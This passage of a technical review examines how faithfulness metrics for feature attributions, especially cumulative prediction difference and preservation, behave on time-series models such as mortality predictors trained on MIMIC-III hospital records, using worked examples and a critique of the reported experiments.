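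The attribution with the lowest infidelity also depends on how the evaluator changes the input. Yeh and colleagues show that if the evaluator removes one feature at a time, the best attributions are the leave-one-out scores. If the evaluator always moves the whole input to the baseline, any attribution that satisfies completeness is optimal. A particular weighting of feature sets of different sizes favours the Shapley value, which averages a feature's effect over all the orders in which features could be added.

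Yeh and colleagues built on a property that Ancona and colleagues call sensitivity-n. An attribution has this property if removing any set of $n$ features changes the output by the sum of their scores. When $n$ is the total number of features, sensitivity-n is the same as completeness. Leave-one-out scores always satisfy it for $n = 1$. Ancona and colleagues prove that the five methods they compare, including integrated gradients and leave-one-out, satisfy it for all $n$ only if the model behaves linearly, because one number per feature isn't enough to describe how features interact.

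Since exact agreement is rare, Ancona and colleagues measure how close each method comes. They draw 100 random sets of each size, remove them, and compute

$$\mathrm{corr}\Big(\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i,\; F(x) - F(x_{\setminus S})\Big)$$

They average this correlation over a thousand inputs per dataset, using sets that range from one feature to about 80% of the input. For a shallow network classifying film reviews, the correlation was at its maximum for almost every set size, because each word contributed almost independently of the others. In all their experiments, the correlation for leave-one-out scores fell as the sets grew. Integrated gradients was better at capturing the joint effects of many features.

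Ancona and colleagues also found that signed scores sometimes matched the output changes almost perfectly, and that removing features with negative scores raised the output. They conclude that real inputs can contain evidence against the class and that attributions can identify it correctly. But on Inception V3, a large image network, the gradient-based methods often got the signs wrong. A signed ranking with such errors could fail a test of support even if the model's strongest features were near the top.

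Sensitivity-n can also fail to separate good methods from bad ones. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) applied it to two image networks and found that every method scored in the lowest tenth of the scale when single pixels were removed at random. Removing 8-by-8 blocks of pixels raised the scores to about 30% of the scale. The single-pixel scores were probably low because, as Yeh and colleagues suggest, removing scattered pixels loses little information when their neighbours remain. Hourly hospital readings might have the same problem, since a missing lactate value often resembles the values just before and after it.

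### Why tests of faithfulness disagree

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) give a more general account of these differences. They argue that faithfulness requires an explanation to be accurate about the model but does not specify what the explanation must claim. A list of scores could be read as a forecast of output changes, a ranking, or a selection of a few important features, and each reading needs its own test.

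They describe a test as three choices made by the evaluator: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to judge the model's response to each one, and how to combine the judgements. For comprehensiveness at a single budget, the only altered input is the record without its top-ranked features, and the judgement is the fall in probability, so there is nothing to combine. For infidelity, the evaluator uses many altered inputs and averages the squared error of the forecast across them.

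Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight existing tests in this form. Infidelity and a correlation test that closely resembles sensitivity-n check whether scores match output changes. Comprehensiveness and deletion curves check whether the prediction depends on the selected features, while sufficiency and similar tests check whether those features are enough to maintain it. The framework covers only tests of a fixed model, so it includes TimeSliver's test of negative scores but not the retraining test of positive ones.

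The proof that the tests can conflict uses a constructed model with four features and a score of 20 on the full input. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The proof compares three attributions. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use the top two features of each attribution, while infidelity uses single-feature removals.

| Scores | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
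|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each test ranks a different attribution first, and any two of the tests rank some pair of attributions in opposite orders.

This conflict arises because the features interact. Cancellation isn't the cause, since removing a feature from this model never raises the score. Removing features 3 and 4 separately lowers the score by 2 and 1, but removing both lowers it by 19, as if each could largely substitute for the other. The first attribution predicts a fall of 3 for that pair, so its infidelity score would no longer be perfect if the evaluator also removed pairs. Even if a test handled signs perfectly, another test could still rank a different attribution best.

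Shanklin and colleagues think an evaluator should justify a choice of test by how people will use the explanation. They consider what the explanation is supposed to explain, which rules govern it, and what purpose it serves. Their example is the notice in which a US lender must give the "principal reasons" for refusing credit. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile and using Shapley values to divide the difference in score among groups of related features. The lender would then report the groups that contributed most to the refusal.

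Three considerations favour a reference profile close to the approval threshold. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the application rather than approving it. An official example compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score. The notice should also help applicants see where they fell short, and comparing them with an unusually strong applicant would do this less well.

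They find it harder to decide how to treat interactions. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to the applicant's risk score, but only when both are present. Missed payments add 3 on their own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, 2 each, so a notice with two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. But correcting either of the interacting problems would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either problem on the notice. If the applicant's credit use was misreported, the notice would give them no reason to check it.

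In the same setting, it can be wrong to rank features only by the strength of their effect. An applicant's steady income might affect the risk score more than anything else, but if it lowers the predicted risk, it isn't a reason for refusal. A notice based on absolute values could still list it as one. Shanklin and colleagues leave how an evaluator should judge the response to each altered application to future work.

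### A reply to Jang and colleagues

Jang and colleagues ranked the same integrated gradients scores in two ways, and the signed ranking did much better on retained accuracy. Because both rankings came from the same attribution, this result can't show that one attribution was more faithful than another. The rankings order features by different properties. Retained accuracy tests how well the kept features support the prediction, so it should favour the signed ranking, which puts supporting features first.

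The reply also applies to rankings A and B in the eight-feature model. As a claim about joint support, B's selection is better than A's, and C's is better still. Net change tests support, so comparing A with B on it can't show that A ranks the strongest features badly. Jang and colleagues call comparisons with sign-aligned attributions inherently unfair. An evaluator can agree with them and still use joint removal to compare rankings that are all meant to list support.

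Jang and colleagues' argument is harder to rebut for unsigned methods. Scores from Extrmask and ContraLSP don't show which features support the prediction, so an evaluator who takes them at face value is testing how strongly features affect it. The sign-aligning bias is a fault in that test, and unsigned scores don't reveal when it has affected a result. Jang and colleagues also want to compare signed and unsigned methods on equal terms, which is impossible with infidelity or with separate tests of positive and negative scores. Cumulative prediction difference allows this comparison because it ignores the direction of each feature's effect, but this also means it can't check whether the selected features support the prediction.

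## How the two step-by-step scores work

To compute cumulative prediction difference (CPD) and cumulative prediction preservation (CPP), an evaluator removes features one at a time and adds up the sizes of the resulting changes in the prediction, so a rise can't offset an earlier fall. CPD starts with the features the attribution scores highest, and CPP starts with those it scores lowest.

### The procedure

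An evaluator computes CPD for one input as follows:

1. Rank the features by the absolute value of their scores, highest first.
2. Run the model on the full input and record the probability of every class.
3. Overwrite the highest-ranked feature that is still in place.
4. Run the model again and add up the absolute changes in all the class probabilities since the previous run.
5. Keep that feature overwritten and return to step 3, until $K$ features are gone.
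6. Sum the $K$ results from step 4.

The procedure for CPP is the same, except that removal starts at the bottom of the ranking. Jang and colleagues write the two scores as

$$\mathrm{CPD}(x) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left\lVert F(x^{\uparrow}_k) - F(x^{\uparrow}_{k+1})\right\rVert_1$$

$$\mathrm{CPP}(x) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left\lVert F(x^{\downarrow}_k) - F(x^{\downarrow}_{k+1})\right\rVert_1$$

Here $x^{\uparrow}_k$ is the input without the $k$ features with the highest absolute scores, and $x^{\downarrow}_k$ is the input without the $k$ features with the lowest. Both equal the full input at $k = 0$. $F$ is the whole list of class probabilities, and the double bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences between two such lists. A higher CPD and a lower CPP are better.

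CPD compares a prediction with the original prediction only in its first step, so it doesn't fit the framework of Shanklin and colleagues, in which every comparison includes the original input.

Jang and colleagues warn that the ranking should not depend on the signs of the attributions. Someone evaluating a signed method could otherwise alternate positive and negative features, which can inflate the score.

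### The eight-feature model again

In the eight-feature model, the contributions are +5, −5, +4, −4 and four times +1, and the score is 4. Suppose the evaluator treats that score as the model's only output and sets $K$ to 4. Ranking A, by absolute value, gives these steps:

| Feature removed | Score afterwards | Size of step | CPD so far | Net change so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | −1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
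| −5 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| +4 | 0 | 4 | 14 | 4 |
| −4 | 4 | 4 | 18 | 0 |

Ranking B, which puts the weakest features first, gives four steps of 1 and a CPD of 4. The numbers swap for CPP because A's lowest four features are the +1s, which give a CPP of 4, while B's lowest four are the strong features, which give 18. A therefore beats B on both CPD and CPP, although B beat A on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

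These two wins aren't independent. With a budget of four out of eight, every feature is in either the top or bottom half, so CPD and CPP always add up to 22, the total strength of all eight features. On a full hospital record with $K = 50$, the two scores still cover different features, but neither covers the 1,436 in between.

CPD can't fall as the budget grows, because every step adds zero or more. CPD values are therefore comparable only at the same budget. A very large budget is useless in this model because every ranking has a CPD of 22 once all eight features have been removed.

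The average strength of a feature here is 2.75, so removing four at random would give an average CPD of 11. Ranking C, the order by signed value, also gives 11, since it removes +5, +4, +1 and +1. C had the best comprehensiveness of the three rankings, but it is no better than chance at finding strong features because it puts the −5 and −4 at the bottom.

### Why CPD is never smaller than the net change

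For a model with one output $f$, let $d_k$ be the fall in the output at step $k$, negative if the output rises. The steps add up to the whole difference between the first and last predictions:

$$f(x) - f(x^{\uparrow}_K) = d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_K$$

Net change is the absolute value of this sum, and CPD is the sum of the absolute values:

$$\left|d_1 + \dots + d_K\right| \;\le\; |d_1| + \dots + |d_K|$$

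The two sides are equal when no step goes against another, as in B, where both are 4, and C, where both are 11. For A, the left side is 0 and the right side is 18.

The gap between CPD and the net change measures the cancellation along this order of removal. If the falls add up to $D$ and the rises to $U$, CPD is $D + U$ and the net change is $|D - U|$, so the gap is $2\min(D, U)$. Unlike the similar formula for additive models, this one works for any model, because the evaluator can observe $D$ and $U$ by recording each rise and fall.

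Reporting the signed difference between the first and last predictions next to CPD would therefore be useful. If CPD is 18 and the signed difference is 0, the prediction fell by a total of 9 and rose by a total of 9. In a neural network, though, a gap between the two numbers could have more than one cause. The original input might contain opposing evidence, or the prediction might swing back and forth because the half-erased inputs are unlike anything in the training data.

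### From one output to several

Jang and colleagues compute CPD from the probabilities of all the classes, which changes its scale. Suppose that removing lactate from the invented patient's record lowers the probability of death from 0.80 to 0.60, as before, and that removing blood pressure next raises it to 0.78. The probability of death changes by 0.20 and then 0.18, a total of 0.38. The probability of survival changes by the same amounts in the opposite direction, so CPD is 0.76, even though the net change in the probability of death is only 0.02.

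With two classes, the distance between probability lists is twice the change in either class's probability. A CPD of 0.34 on the mortality task, about what integrated gradients achieves with $K = 50$, therefore means the probability of death moved by a total of 0.17 over the fifty removals. For the same reason, an evaluator should double the net change in this probability before comparing it with CPD.

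With more than two classes, CPD can also count changes that don't involve the predicted class. Suppose a classifier of wearable-sensor readings assigns probabilities of 0.60 to walking, 0.30 to cycling and 0.10 to running. If removing a reading swaps the probabilities of cycling and running, the step adds 0.40 to CPD although the probability of walking hasn't changed. An attribution for walking could correctly give that reading a score of zero and get a lower CPD as a result. Measuring only the predicted class would avoid this mismatch but would miss changes among the other classes.

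### Strength counts and sign does not

In an additive model, removing a feature changes the output by that feature's strength, whatever else is missing. With $c_i$ for the contribution of feature $i$,

$$\mathrm{CPD} = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } K} |c_i|$$

and CPP is the same sum over the bottom $K$. If the top $K$ leaves out a feature stronger than one it contains, exchanging the two raises CPD. The highest possible CPD therefore comes from selecting the $K$ strongest features, and the lowest possible CPP from putting the $K$ weakest at the bottom. A correct ranking by strength does both at every budget, including on inputs where cancellation would put it last under joint removal.

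This guarantee applies to the additive output. If the model converts its score into a probability, the size of a step also depends on which features have already been removed, so the guarantee no longer holds.

The formula also shows how little of an attribution the two scores use. They depend only on the order of removal, which comes from the absolute values. For the eight-feature model, all of these attributions have a CPD of 18 and a CPP of 4, provided the evaluator breaks ties in the same way:

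- the exact signed scores
- the exact strengths without signs
- the exact scores with every sign reversed
- the exact scores multiplied by a thousand

Infidelity, the measure that treats scores as a forecast, gives a perfect result only to the first of these.

A signed method can therefore raise its CPD by finding features that oppose the prediction, even if it labels them as support. Sign errors like those that Ancona and colleagues found would leave CPD unchanged as long as the strengths were in the right order. A high CPD for integrated gradients is evidence that it locates influential readings, but not that a reading it marks as raising the risk of death does so.

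An evaluator could check the signs without running the model again. At each step, removing a feature should lower the probability of the predicted class if the feature's score is positive and raise it if the score is negative. In the eight-feature model, the exact signed scores would pass this check at all four steps, and the reversed scores would fail it at all four. The evaluator could report the result alongside CPD for signed methods and omit it for unsigned ones.

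### Removing features in groups

The formula removes one feature per step. An evaluator might remove several at a time to save computation, but their effects can then cancel within the step. This is what happens to ranking A in the eight-feature model with $K = 4$:

| Features per step | Sizes of steps | CPD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 5, 4, 4 | 18 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 3, then the remaining 1 | 4, 4 | 8 |
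| 4 | 0 | 0 |

With two features per step, the evaluator removes the +5 and −5 together, then the +4 and −4. The score is 4 after each step, so A's CPD is zero. Ranking B's top features all push the score in the same direction, so its CPD is 4 at every group size. B therefore beats A when the groups contain two or four features and loses when they contain one or three.

Merging neighbouring steps can never raise CPD, for the same reason that CPD is never below the net change. But A's result rises from 0 to 8 when the group size goes from two to three, because this moves the boundaries between groups instead of just merging neighbouring steps. With all $K$ features in one group, CPD equals the net change. A reported CPD is hard to interpret without the group size, and two methods should be compared only at the same group size.

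The choice of feature raises the same problem. For example, if an evaluator removed all 48 of a patient's lactate values in one step, an early value could offset a later one, as could happen in Li and Padman's test.

Larger units help when neighbouring values carry nearly the same information, as with the blocks of pixels in *Restricting the Flow*. Removing whole blocks or hours changes the model's output more, but some of the effects within each one cancel out. Running the test at two or three group sizes would show whether the ranking of the methods depends on the size.

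### Cost

CPD takes $K + 1$ model runs per input, one on the full input and one after each removal, while net change takes two. With $K = 50$, scoring one attribution method on all 22,988 hospital admissions would take about 1.17 million runs for CPD and about 46,000 for net change. Adding CPP would take another $K$ runs per input, since it can reuse the prediction on the full input.

Setting the budget as a share of the input can require many more runs. For a 10% budget on PAM, CPD takes 1,021 runs per input.

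The ranking is known before the first removal, so the evaluator can prepare all the reduced inputs in advance and run them in batches. The same runs supply the net change, the deletion curve and CPD at every smaller budget. The computation is manageable for the small networks common in time series research, but removing features in groups is much more tempting when a large model has long inputs.

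### Scoring explanations of a change in prediction

Both scores, as Jang and colleagues define them, test the explanation of a single prediction. Hospital monitoring systems update their predictions as new readings arrive, and a clinician may want to know why a patient's risk has just changed. In *Delta-XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025) point out that a sepsis risk of 50% is good news for a patient who was at 90% and bad news for one who was at 10%. They adapt CPD and CPP to test explanations of such changes. The paper appeared at ICLR in 2026, and its six authors include all three from *TIMING*.

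Their solution is to treat the change as if it were a prediction. If the model $f$ reads a window of the most recent hours, let $X_1$ be the window at the earlier time and $X_2$ the window at the later time. They define a new function

$$g(X) = f(X_2) - f(X_1)$$

where $X$ covers both windows, and put $g$ in place of $F$ in the formulas for CPD and CPP. With 48-hour windows one hour apart and 32 variables, $X$ contains 1,568 readings, most of which belong to both windows.

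Suppose a patient's risk has risen from 0.50 to 0.75, a change of 0.25. Removing an old lactate reading lowers both predictions by 0.10, to 0.40 and 0.65. The change is still 0.25, so this step adds nothing to CPD. The two effects should cancel, because the question is what caused the rise. Removing the newest blood pressure reading then lowers only the later prediction, from 0.65 to 0.50. The change falls to 0.10, so this step adds 0.15 for this class, or 0.30 with both classes counted. Each run of $g$ requires two runs of $f$, so the test takes twice as much computation.

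The attribution must also explain the change. Kim and colleagues apply 14 existing methods to $g$, most of them without modification. For integrated gradients with a fixed baseline, the result equals the scores for the later prediction minus the scores for the earlier one. Subtracting scores doesn't work for every method. Dynamask, which learns a mask, had a CPD of 0.14 when they subtracted its scores and 11.72 when they applied it to $g$ directly.

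In their main tests, they compare predictions one step apart, remove 50 readings, and take the absolute values of signed scores. They replace each removed reading with the last earlier value (forward-filling) because zeros and averages can produce unrealistic records. With the same attributions, CPD was 28.12 with zeros, 14.85 with averages, and 12.98 with forward-filling. The forward-filled records were also the least unusual of the three according to a separate generative model.

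They conclude that zeros and averages exaggerate the changes in prediction. That is probably part of the explanation, but forward-filling also changes the input less. If a patient's lactate has been dangerously high and steady for ten hours, forward-filling the latest reading leaves the record unchanged, so the step adds nothing to CPD however much the model relies on lactate. Forward-filling tests the effect of what was new in a reading, so it suits questions about change better than questions about the overall level of risk.

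#### Additions to CPD and CPP

Kim and colleagues list three limitations of the original scores and propose an addition for each. One is that CPD ignores the order of the features within the top $K$. In an additive model this is exactly right: removing the strong features of the eight-feature model in the order 4, 4, 5, 5 gives the same 18 as 5, 5, 4, 4. They therefore average CPD over all budgets up to $K$ and call the result the area under prediction difference (AUPD):

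$$\mathrm{AUPD} = \frac{1}{2K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\mathrm{CPD}(k) + \mathrm{CPD}(k-1)\big)$$

A change at an early step is included in more of these values than a later one, so it gets more weight. With $K = 4$, the weights of the four steps are 7/8, 5/8, 3/8 and 1/8. Changes of 5, 5, 4 and 4 therefore score 9.5, while the same changes in the order 4, 4, 5, 5 score 8.5. With $K = 50$, the first step has 99 times the weight of the last, so the result depends heavily on the first few features. AUPP, the same average of CPP, gives the most weight to the lowest-ranked features.

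The second limitation is that a reading stays in the window for many hours, and its score can differ from one prediction to the next. Kim and colleagues average each reading's scores across nearby predictions, rank the readings by these averages, and recompute the two step-by-step scores as macro prediction difference and macro prediction preservation. The averages include predictions made after the one under test, so the macro scores evaluate a smoothed explanation that a clinician couldn't have seen at the time. Positive and negative scores can also cancel. A reading that scores +0.10 for one prediction and −0.10 for the next has an average of zero, unless the evaluator takes absolute values first.

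The third addition tests the relative sizes of the scores as well as their order. It is the correlation between each removed feature's score and the absolute change at its step, calculated over the top $K$ and bottom $K$ features together. Suppose an attribution gives the eight features scores from 8 down to 1, in the order of ranking A. Its CPD is still 18, but its correlation with the actual changes is 0.92, compared with 1 for the exact strengths. Doubling all the scores wouldn't change the correlation.

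#### An earlier version for the newest readings

The averages over budgets first appeared in *DeltaSHAP* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025). Its test is narrower because it explains how the newest set of readings changes a prediction, so it removes readings only from the last hour. It also uses a single output, the probability of the bad outcome, so its values lack the factor of two. Its AUPD is the plain average of CPD at budgets 1 to $K$, which gives ranking A 11.75 instead of 9.5. Values from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

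The budget for both scores depends on how many variables the hospital measured in that hour. Suppose it measured 10 out of 32. For a 25% budget, the evaluator removes the top 3 variables for AUPD. For AUPP, it removes up to 25 from the bottom, enough to cover the 22 unmeasured variables and 3 measured ones. Removing an unmeasured variable has no effect, because the model was already using the forward-filled value.

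DeltaSHAP, the paper's proposed attribution method, scores only the measured variables, so the unmeasured ones are removed first and add nothing to its AUPP. If a method gives some credit to forward-filled values, measured variables will be removed earlier, which can raise its AUPP. This penalty is reasonable if the goal is to explain the effect of the new measurements, but it would be unfair to a method meant to explain the whole prediction, since old values can still affect it.

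*DeltaSHAP* also measures how much worse the model gets at separating patients who deteriorate from those who don't as features are removed. These tests need the patients' real outcomes. They compare each reduced dataset with the original, so opposing effects among the features removed for a patient can cancel again.

Kim and colleagues argue in the same paper that clinicians need to know whether a reading raised or lowered the risk. But all of these tests, and the numerical tests of faithfulness in *Delta-XAI*, rank features by absolute score, so reversing every sign in an attribution would not change its results. The later paper does look at direction in a case study, where a sharp fall in blood pressure raises the predicted risk and a rise in oxygen saturation lowers it. Both effects agree with medical knowledge, which makes the explanation plausible but not necessarily faithful.

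## What the experiments found

Jang and colleagues ran their main experiments on the MIMIC-III hospital records. They used a small recurrent network, which reads each patient's 48 hours of data in order before predicting death or survival. They compared 13 existing attribution methods with one of their own and averaged each result over five random cross-validation repetitions. They replaced removed readings with zeros, or with averages in some comparisons.

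### One set of scores in two orders

The most direct test of the cancellation argument changes only the order of removal. Jang and colleagues ranked the same integrated gradients scores by signed value and by absolute value, and set both beside three recent methods:

| Ranking | Retained accuracy, 10% removed (lower is better) | CPD, $K = 50$ (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, signed | 0.855 | 0.248 |
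| Extrmask | 0.930 | 0.204 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute | 0.974 | 0.342 |
| ContraLSP | 0.981 | 0.013 |
| TimeX++ | 0.991 | 0.027 |

The signed ranking did better on one measure and the absolute ranking on the other, as expected from the argument. Removing features changed the predicted class for 14.5% of patients under the signed ranking, compared with 2.6% under the absolute ranking. But CPD was more than a quarter lower under the signed ranking, presumably because it puts the strongest opposing readings last. Both differences are several times the standard errors.

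In their conference slides, Jang and colleagues present this as aligned integrated gradients reaching the state of the art under existing metrics. Their published comparison covers only one of those metrics, retained accuracy, and they don't report comprehensiveness or sufficiency for the signed ranking.

The same table also suggests that sign alignment is only part of the explanation. The signed ranking puts supporting readings first by design, yet it beats Extrmask on both measures. If Extrmask's only fault were ignoring opposing readings, its CPD should be near 0.248. It is 0.204, so Extrmask probably also misses some strong supporting readings or ranks them too low.

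### TIMING

Jang and colleagues propose TIMING, a modification of integrated gradients described in the paper of the same name. With a baseline of zeros, ordinary integrated gradients shrinks every value in the record by the same factor at each step along the path. Halfway along, all 48 lactate values are half their real size, but the pattern of their rise and fall is unchanged. Ordinary integrated gradients therefore never tests how the network responds when a pattern over time breaks, and the shrunken records may be unlike any real patient's.

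TIMING keeps randomly chosen stretches of the record at their real values and shrinks the rest. At each point along the path, it draws 50 stretches, each covering 10 to 48 hours of one variable. I estimate that this would leave a little over half of the record intact. A reading's score is its value times its average gradient at the points where TIMING was shrinking it. Because the baseline keeps changing, the scores don't have to add up to a difference between two predictions, so TIMING doesn't guarantee completeness.

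With $K = 50$, TIMING's CPD was 0.366, compared with 0.342 for integrated gradients. Keeping single readings at random instead of whole stretches gave 0.350 to 0.354, so the stretches seem to help a little. With averages as replacements, the gap was smaller, with TIMING at 0.177 and integrated gradients at 0.172.

These leads are small compared with the standard errors, which are about 0.021 with zeros and 0.011 with averages. If every method was tested on the same five divisions of the data, the difference between two methods may vary less than the individual scores do, but Jang and colleagues don't report how much it varies. They also tried 12 settings for the number and length of the stretches. CPD ranged from 0.345 to 0.366, always above integrated gradients, and the setting they use elsewhere is the best of the 12. If they picked it by this score, the result slightly overstates CPD's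 lead.

For two patients who died, TIMING gave its highest scores to lactate, which fits clinical knowledge. For one of these patients, the signed methods all highlighted lactate, while the unsigned methods did not clearly do so. This is evidence that the signed explanations are plausible, not that they are faithful.

### Joint removal and CPD pick different winners

In the main comparison on MIMIC-III, CPD removes 50 or 100 readings one by one, while the older measures remove 20% of the record at once. The table shows eight of the 14 methods. GradSHAP is related to integrated gradients and averages over randomly drawn baselines. Augmented occlusion is feature occlusion with replacement values taken from other patients.

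| Method | CPD, $K = 50$ | CPD, $K = 100$ | Retained accuracy | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMING | 0.366 | 0.505 | 0.975 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.342 | 0.469 | 0.974 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| GradSHAP | 0.327 | 0.447 | 0.975 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| Extrmask | 0.204 | 0.281 | 0.932 | −0.084 | 0.234 |
| Augmented occlusion | 0.120 | 0.177 | 0.975 | 0.015 | −0.007 |
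| Dynamask | 0.052 | 0.079 | 0.974 | 0.001 | 0.016 |
| Feature occlusion | 0.016 | 0.034 | 0.991 | 0.016 | −0.003 |
| ContraLSP | 0.013 | 0.028 | 0.921 | −0.071 | 0.127 |

Extrmask and ContraLSP are far ahead on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, where the gradient methods score close to zero. On CPD, the gradient methods take the first three places, Extrmask comes fourth, and ContraLSP comes last of the 14 methods.

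The sufficiency values are close to those in the two methods' original papers, so Jang and colleagues don't seem to have put either method at a disadvantage on this dataset.

For integrated gradients, rises and falls in probability seem to have cancelled out. Removing its top 100 readings in sequence moved the probability of death by a total of about 0.23 per patient, half its CPD, but removing 20% of the record lowered the predicted class's probability by 0.001 on average. The cancellation could have happened within each record, as the argument claims, or between patients, because comprehensiveness averages positive and negative changes together.

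Cross-entropy helps to tell these apart, because a change in one patient's prediction can't offset a change in another's. It was 0.132 for integrated gradients, close to the lowest value of any method (0.095) and well below Extrmask's 0.485. Most patients' predictions therefore seem to have ended near where they began, which favours cancellation within records. The average net change at $K = 50$ would be better evidence and could be computed from the same model runs, but Jang and colleagues don't report it.

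### The budgets differ

The columns of that table report results for different removals. A record has 1,536 cells, one for each variable at each hour, so 50 cells are 3.3% of it and 100 cells are 6.5%. If 20% means 20% of all cells, the joint measures remove 307 cells.

Jang and colleagues don't say whether their percentages count every cell or only those with a measurement, but a separate CPD test with a 10% budget suggests they count every cell. All seven methods in that test score higher than they did at $K = 100$. For example, integrated gradients rises from 0.469 to 0.549 and ContraLSP from 0.028 to 0.051. CPD can't fall as the budget grows, so the 10% budget must exceed 100 cells for at least some patients, which means more than 1,000 cells are counted in those patients' records. Few patients are likely to have that many measurements in 48 hours, whereas 10% of all cells is about 154.

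The older measures, which Jang and colleagues took from Enguehard and from Liu and colleagues, suggest the same conclusion. In time_interpret, Enguehard's software library for explaining time series models, the budget is a proportion of the input and defaults to 20%. It is unclear whether the TIMING experiments used this library, but counting all cells appears to be the convention.

The best-scoring method can change with the number of cells removed, even when the measure stays the same. With 10% removed, ContraLSP's retained accuracy was 0.981, worse than the 0.974 of integrated gradients (lower is better). With 20% removed, it was 0.921, the best of any method. Extrmask's accuracy barely changed, from 0.930 to 0.932. Comparing CPD at $K = 50$ with comprehensiveness at 20% therefore mixes the effect of removing cells together or in sequence with the effect of how many are removed.

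### Cancellation does not explain ContraLSP's result

CPD is never smaller than the net change, and with two classes it is at least twice the net change in either probability. ContraLSP's CPD of 0.028 at $K = 100$ therefore means that removing its top 100 cells together would change either probability by at most 0.014 on average. Those cells have little effect on the prediction whether they are removed together or one at a time. The low CPD can't be due to cancellation, which only reduces the net change.

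ContraLSP's CPD at 10% is 0.051, so by the same inequality its top 154 cells can account for at most 0.026 of its comprehensiveness of 0.127. If the tests otherwise match, at least 0.10 of that 0.127 comes from the cells between the 154th and the 307th. This fits the rise in the share of patients whose predictions changed, from 1.9% at 10% to 7.9% at 20%. Both percentages come from joint removal, so the larger budget alone can have a large effect.

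The order of ContraLSP's top cells also seems to carry little information. Its first 50 cells add 0.013 to CPD and the next 50 add 0.015. When a ranking puts the strongest cells first, later cells should usually add less, as they do for integrated gradients (0.342, then 0.127). ContraLSP pushes its mask values towards 0 or 1, so a few hundred cells may be almost tied near 1. Removing 50 of them would then take a more or less arbitrary sample, while removing 20% of the record would take most of them.

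Ties can't be the whole explanation. A comprehensiveness of 0.127 implies a CPD of at least 0.254 by the 307th cell. If that were spread evenly, the first 50 cells would contribute 0.041, three times their actual contribution, so later removals must have larger effects. That could happen if the network's predicted probability of survival is close to 1 and barely changes until much of the evidence has been removed.

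ContraLSP's ranking is still not good as measured by CPD. Integrated gradients had already reached 0.549 with 10% removed. But a low CPD at $K = 50$ is weak evidence that ContraLSP ignores opposing features in particular, because its top cells also show little sign of being strong supporting features.

Extrmask's CPD levels off, rising from 0.204 at 50 cells to 0.281 at 100 and 0.305 at about 154. But its comprehensiveness of 0.234 at 20% requires a CPD of at least 0.467 at that point, so the next 153 cells would have to add at least 0.16, after the previous 54 added only 0.024. The effects may pick up again for the same reason as ContraLSP's, or the code for comprehensiveness may differ from the code for CPD in some way that the paper doesn't mention. Computing both measures on the same removed cells would show which explanation is right.

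### The curves for the lowest-ranked readings

Jang and colleagues report CPP, the score for the lowest-ranked readings, only as curves for MIMIC-III, at budgets of 10%, 20% and 40%. They conclude from these curves that readings which Extrmask and ContraLSP treat as unimportant can significantly affect the prediction. This is evidence against using those masks to rank readings by the strength of their effect. It is less direct evidence for the researchers' claim that the masks drop negative features, because CPP does not measure the direction of an effect.

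The captions describe a "random masking of observed points alongside all missing points", which is hard to reconcile with the definition of CPP, where points are removed in order of their ranking. If the percentages here count only observed readings, the CPP and CPD budgets also differ.

Missing cells are worth treating separately because they can favor integrated gradients. Jang and colleagues fill every gap in a record with the same constant. If that constant is zero, overwriting a missing cell with zero does nothing. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline also gives such a cell a score of exactly zero, because its formula multiplies by the distance from the baseline. All the missing cells would then sit at the bottom of its ranking, and its CPP would stay at zero until the evaluator had removed them all. Other methods don't necessarily give missing cells a score of zero. Masking the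 missing cells for every method would remove this advantage in CPP but not in CPD, where a method that ranks missing cells highly would waste some of its removals on them.

### Why feature occlusion scores so badly

Feature occlusion has a CPD of 0.016 at $K = 50$, less than a twentieth of the score for integrated gradients. This is strange because occlusion measures almost the same thing as the test. It overwrites one cell at a time and records how much the prediction changes. If it overwrites with zeros, as the test does, its top cell is the one whose removal changes the prediction most, so no method can have a higher CPD at $K = 1$.

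That makes the gap at $K = 50$ harder to explain. Occlusion's first step can contribute at most its total of 0.016, so the same limit applies to the first step of integrated gradients. The other 49 steps of integrated gradients would then have to add at least 0.326. An additive model could not produce this gap, because exact occlusion would rank every cell by its true strength and perform best at every $K$.

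Part of this result could be because some readings, such as lactate at hours 10 and 11, can stand in for each other. Occlusion gives such readings low scores. Integrated gradients can assign credit to both, so it may do better once the evaluator removes many cells.

A mismatch in replacement values seems at least as likely. Jang and colleagues say feature occlusion uses zeros or uniform noise but don't specify which they used. If they used noise, putting it into a missing cell could change the prediction and give that cell a high score. Removing the same cell in the CPD test would have no effect if the constant in missing cells is zero. Augmented occlusion would have this problem less often, because the value it borrows from another patient will often be missing too. Its CPD is 0.120, more than seven times that of feature occlusion.

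Two other results fit this explanation. On synthetic data with no missing values, feature occlusion does nearly as well as integrated gradients, with a CPD of 0.191 against 0.196. On MIMIC-III, the first 50 cells in feature occlusion's ranking add less to CPD than the next 50 (0.016 against 0.018), so the ranking may have little to do with the test. FIT and WinIT have nearly identical scores (0.015 and 0.020), which suggests the same may also be true of them.

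Jang and colleagues don't include a random ranking, which would show whether these scores are better than chance. CPD at $K = 1$ would be even more useful, because if feature occlusion didn't come first there, it must have used a different replacement from the test.

### Other datasets and networks

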